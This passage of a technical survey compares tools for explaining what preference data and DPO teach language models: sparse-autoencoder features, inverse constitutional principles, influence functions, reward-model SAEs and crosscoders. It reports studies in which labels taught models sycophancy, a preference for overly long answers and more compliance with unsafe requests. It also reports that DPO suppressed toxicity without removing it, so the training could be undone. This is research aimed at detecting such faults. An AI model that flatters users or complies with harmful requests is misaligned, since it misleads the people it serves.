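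A developer who mixed the LMArena and Anthropic data would train on opposite preferences about refusals. A heatmap of a single pair could not show this conflict.

The features predict the labels with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. They therefore capture about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. Some annotators also wrote down their reasons, which the method never used. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that at least one active feature matched the written reason, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

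Movva and colleagues also tested the refusal feature by flipping the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which it was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes was right on 8.9% of the safety questions in a benchmark where chance is 25%. Training on the flipped labels raised this to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other questions. This is better evidence than a correlation, but flipping a label adds an example that favors refusing as well as removing one that favors complying. Leaving the pairs out would better measure the harm done by the original votes.

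The names are the weakest part. To check each one, a language model reads 300 further pairs and judges which response in each pair fits the name better. These judgements had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the feature's values, which corresponds to about 11% of the variance. On average, 19.6 of the 32 names passed a significance test, and Movva and colleagues discarded the rest. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so a name that passes may still describe its feature poorly. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which applies a similar method to AI judges, checks names only on pairs where the feature is strongly active, which is an easier test.

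An accurate name can still mislead. Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. Without the examples, the result looks like hostility to environmental concerns, even though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method would therefore be little help in explaining why annotators prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney".

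### Written principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, summarise a preference dataset as a short list of principles. In constitutional AI, developers write such a list, called a constitution, and a language model judges responses by it. The inverse problem starts from the judgements and looks for the constitution $c$ that maximises

$$\text{agreement}\big(p_o,\; p_M(c)\big),$$

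where $p_o$ stands for the original preferences and $p_M(c)$ for those of a language model $M$ that follows the constitution. A limit on the number of principles keeps the list readable.

A language model first reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each principle to every pair. The algorithm drops principles that don't help reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes.

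The testing is essential because a language model can suggest a sensible reason for almost any choice. When Findeis and colleagues left out the testing, agreement fell on every dataset and was no better than chance on preferences that most people would reject.

They also planted known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, in sets of 30 pairs, and the resulting constitutions often came close to them. In a harder test, they flipped the labels in a set of human preferences, so that the worse response counted as the better one. On unseen pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the flipped labels without a constitution and 66% with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so agreement also depends on how well the model applies the principles. With the original labels, a constitution made almost no difference because the models already shared those preferences,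 so high agreement on ordinary data is weak evidence for the principles.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well and that none of them proves what the annotators were thinking. One principle they found favours "overly lengthy" responses. It applied to 97.1% of pairs in a dataset from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, and agreed with the votes on 57.1% of those pairs. Few voters would say they chose a response because it was overly long, but a model trained on their votes could still learn to favour such responses.

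Movva and colleagues compared their SAE features with the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, using the ten strongest from each method per dataset. Of the 50 from each method, 43 features and 28 principles significantly predicted the labels. The principles were broader and missed the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers. On a dataset of safety judgements, however, eight of the ten principles remained significant in a regression that included both lists, compared with four of the ten features.

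Either kind of list can miss reasons that work only in combination. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports correlations with the preference label of 0.017 for sentiment and −0.007 for politeness, but argues that such features can still help a model when it combines them with others. For example, politeness might matter only when the user is upset.

### What a reward model responds to

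Some developers train a separate reward model on the preference labels, then use it to train the final model. Researchers can train an SAE on the reward model's activations to describe what it learned from the labels, which may differ from what the annotators rewarded. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so developers who use it would have to train one on the same preference pairs.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that computes its score from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Each feature's contribution to the score can be calculated exactly, much like a token's weight in a loss. The features' names are less certain because GPT-4o supplies them after reading texts that activate each feature. In *SparseRM* (2025), four of the ten most prominent features for a truthfulness test have names about judging whether a statement is correct,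 while the other six names have no direct connection to judging correctness.

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) is more cautious and doesn't claim that its features cause good reasoning. The features' average activity differed by only about 0.1 between the two classes of solutions, and the differences were spread over many features. One feature seemed to represent procedural language, with tokens such as "formula" and "remember", but it also responded to common function words.

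Intervening on the features or the data gives better evidence than naming the features. *SAFER* (2025) selects safety-related features and uses them to corrupt or clean the preference data. Liu (2026), in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, uses SAEs to detect and correct unstable judgements without retraining the reward model, and reports far fewer wrong preferences on harmlessness and hallucination tests.

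### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Suppose a developer notices that a model flatters its users and wants to know which preference pairs taught it to. The direct method would be to leave out one pair, retrain the model and measure the difference, then repeat this for every pair. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let $\ell_d$ be the loss on training example $d$ and $L$ the loss on a few test examples that represent the behaviour. The influence of $d$ is

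$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_d .$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. The influence is the rate at which $L$ changes as $d$ gets more weight in training. For a model with one parameter, a test gradient of 0.5, a training gradient of 0.2 and a curvature of 4 give an influence of −0.025. The negative sign means that giving $d$ more weight lowers the test loss.

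Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this by flipping some of the labels in 15,000 preference pairs to favour longer responses (6.56% of the labels) or, in a second version, sycophantic ones (4.17%). After training a reward model on each version, they ranked the pairs by influence. A flipped pair ranked as more harmful than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for other ranking methods. When they applied the method to the original labels, human annotators found 47 mislabelled pairs among the 100 ranked most harmful, and 13 among 100 random pairs.

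The developer must already suspect the fault, because the test examples define it. To look for length bias, Min and colleagues used test pairs whose chosen responses were concise and helpful. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but the score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 when the test pairs came from a different dataset.

A controlled test of influence functions on ordinary language-model training gave mixed results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence with a certain property from the training data and trained a second model without them. If only the model trained on all the data learned the property, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, so a good method should rank them highly. The removed sentences filled up to 86% of the top ten places for constructions such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself"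 and at most 35% for facts. A keyword search reached 100% for reflexive pronouns. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the top sentences often mentioned only Paris or only France.

Some of these apparent errors may be real influences. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also teaches the model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. The models were also small, and the test didn't involve preference data.

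The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. It also considers one example at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of a group. If sycophancy comes from a weak signal spread across a whole dataset, as Blank and colleagues found, removing any single pair would change almost nothing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples.

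Influence functions also tend to favour training examples that share wording with the test example. To avoid this, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) measures each example's influence on a concept, represented by a direction in the model's activations, instead of on a particular output. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice, then removed the examples with the highest influence scores and retrained. This lowered the model's "evil" score more than filtering with ordinary influence functions did. A simpler method, which only measures how strongly each example activates the concept, often did about as well as ordinary influence functions and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds.

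Leaving out the Hessian reduces influence to a dot product between two gradients. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses this shortcut to score the responses a model generates during reinforcement learning. Dutulescu and colleagues' GAW-PO scores rejected tokens similarly, but uses the chosen responses in place of test examples, so its weights are rough estimates of each token's influence. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, the version without the Hessian was consistently the weakest of three, though they scored whole sentences rather than tokens.

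### Predicting what DPO will change

Features of the data are more useful if they predict how training will change the model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open preference dataset. They used an SAE to find which groups of features were more active in chosen than in rejected responses. They then trained the model with DPO and measured the same features in its responses to Dolci prompts before and after training. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variance in the actual changes. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data, accounted for 58%.

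Some of the predicted changes were unwelcome. The data favoured complying with certain unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. It also became more sycophantic about speculative physics. The match between predicted and observed changes is unusually direct evidence of a link between the labels and the finished model, but the responses came from prompts in the training dataset, so the match may be looser on new kinds of prompt. The 90% figure also validates only the features, not the names GPT-5-mini gave them.

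Bhalla and colleagues also tried to prevent the model from learning certain traits. One of their methods, which resembles a mask, finds the tokens that express a trait and removes them from training. For bold text, tables and other formatting, this was one of the two most effective methods, although removing one style often reduced others too. For broad traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, which they had planted in 5% of the data, it was less reliable than changing the reward or the prompt. Token weights should therefore be better at isolating preferences expressed in a few tokens than preferences spread through a whole response.

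Removing whole examples didn't always work either. When the researchers filtered out questionable fan fiction by searching for typical patterns, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They suspect that related examples elsewhere in the data had the same effect as the ones they removed.

### How DPO reduced toxicity in one model

You can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model has lost an ability or merely stopped using it. Lee, Bai and colleagues investigated this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT2-medium, a small, old language model. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then searched the model's feed-forward layers for parameters that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights. These layers contain pairs of key and value vectors. When the model's internal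 summary of the text matches a key vector, the layer adds the corresponding value vector, which makes certain words more likely. Several of the value vectors they found promoted insults and swear words.

They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of the same sentences. The same classifier had been used to generate the toxic continuations, so the feature the labels rewarded was known. The table gives average toxicity scores on prompts designed to provoke toxic responses.

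| Model | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 |
| Original, with the toxic direction subtracted | 0.245 |
| After DPO | 0.208 |
| After DPO, with seven toxic key vectors made ten times longer | 0.458 |

DPO barely changed any parameters, including the toxic value vectors. Many tiny changes in earlier layers moved the internal summary away from the region that activates those vectors. Lengthening seven key vectors enlarged that region and restored the original level of toxicity. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to bypass the toxic vectors and could still produce toxic text. Lengthening the same key vectors in the original model would be a useful control, since it might make that model more toxic too.

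A heatmap of the rejected responses might have correctly highlighted the swear words, which the labels did penalise. But it would have looked the same if DPO had erased the toxic vectors, and whether they were erased affects how easily someone could undo the training.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Lee and colleagues knew which concept to look for, but researchers can use a crosscoder to find changes without choosing a concept in advance. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE trained on the activations of two models at once, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. For each feature, it learns one direction in each model. If the direction in the earlier model has a length of zero, the feature appears to be new.

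*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways a crosscoder can make an old concept look new. The penalty that keeps features sparse can shrink the earlier model's direction for a concept to zero even though that model uses the concept. The crosscoder can also give the later model a single feature for something the earlier model represents with a combination of features. For example, if the earlier model combined "refusal" with "danger", the crosscoder might report refusing dangerous requests as a new feature.

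*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the network for features that the two models don't share. The paper tests this method on ten models with deliberately trained behaviours. It counts a success only if steering (adding the feature's direction to the model's activations) supports the interpretation. The method succeeded on all ten models, while an earlier design succeeded on six. But all ten were narrowly fine-tuned, so Sheshadri and colleagues' warning about narrowly trained behaviours applies here too. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how interpretable such test models are depends strongly on the training method.

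Crosscoders need a lot of data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which extends the method to models with different designs, used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. A crosscoder also can't show which preference pairs caused a change or whether annotators intended it.

### Token weights and post-hoc tools compared

| Tool | Unit of explanation | Access needed | Cost | Question it addresses | Validation so far |
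|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token weights | A position in one response | The training run | From a word count to training two extra models | What did training push on? | Exact in the loss; a few retraining runs with other weights |
| SAE features of preference data | A property that recurs across pairs | Preference pairs and labels | Embeddings and many language-model judgements | What did the label reward? | Flipped labels and annotators' own reasons; names often fit poorly |
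| Written principles | A sentence | Preference pairs and labels | Language-model calls for each pair | What did the label reward? | Planted principles and unseen pairs |
| Influence functions | A training example | Training data and gradients | About 11 hours for 100,000 pairs in one study | Which examples shaped a behaviour? | Planted label errors and retraining; weak on facts |
| SAEs on reward models | A feature of the reward model | Its activations | Training an SAE | What did the reward model learn? | Some interventions, but many results rest on names |
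| Crosscoders | A feature that changed | Activations of both models | Up to 100 million activation pairs | What did the model learn? | Steering and trained-in behaviours; false "new" features |
| Analysis of internal mechanisms | A group of parameters | Both models' parameters | Expert work on one behaviour | How did the model change? | Toxicity restored in one small model |

Developers can combine these tools. For example, a developer might use an SAE to find that annotators favoured bold headings, then add up the token weights on headings across the dataset to see how heavily training weighted them. Comparing responses generated before and after training would show whether the model now writes more headings.

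Most of these tools depend on a language model to name what they find, and many of their errors arise at this step. With token weights, the reader does the naming. Someone who sees "Canberra" highlighted and concludes that annotators rewarded accuracy has named a feature from a single example, without testing the name on other pairs.
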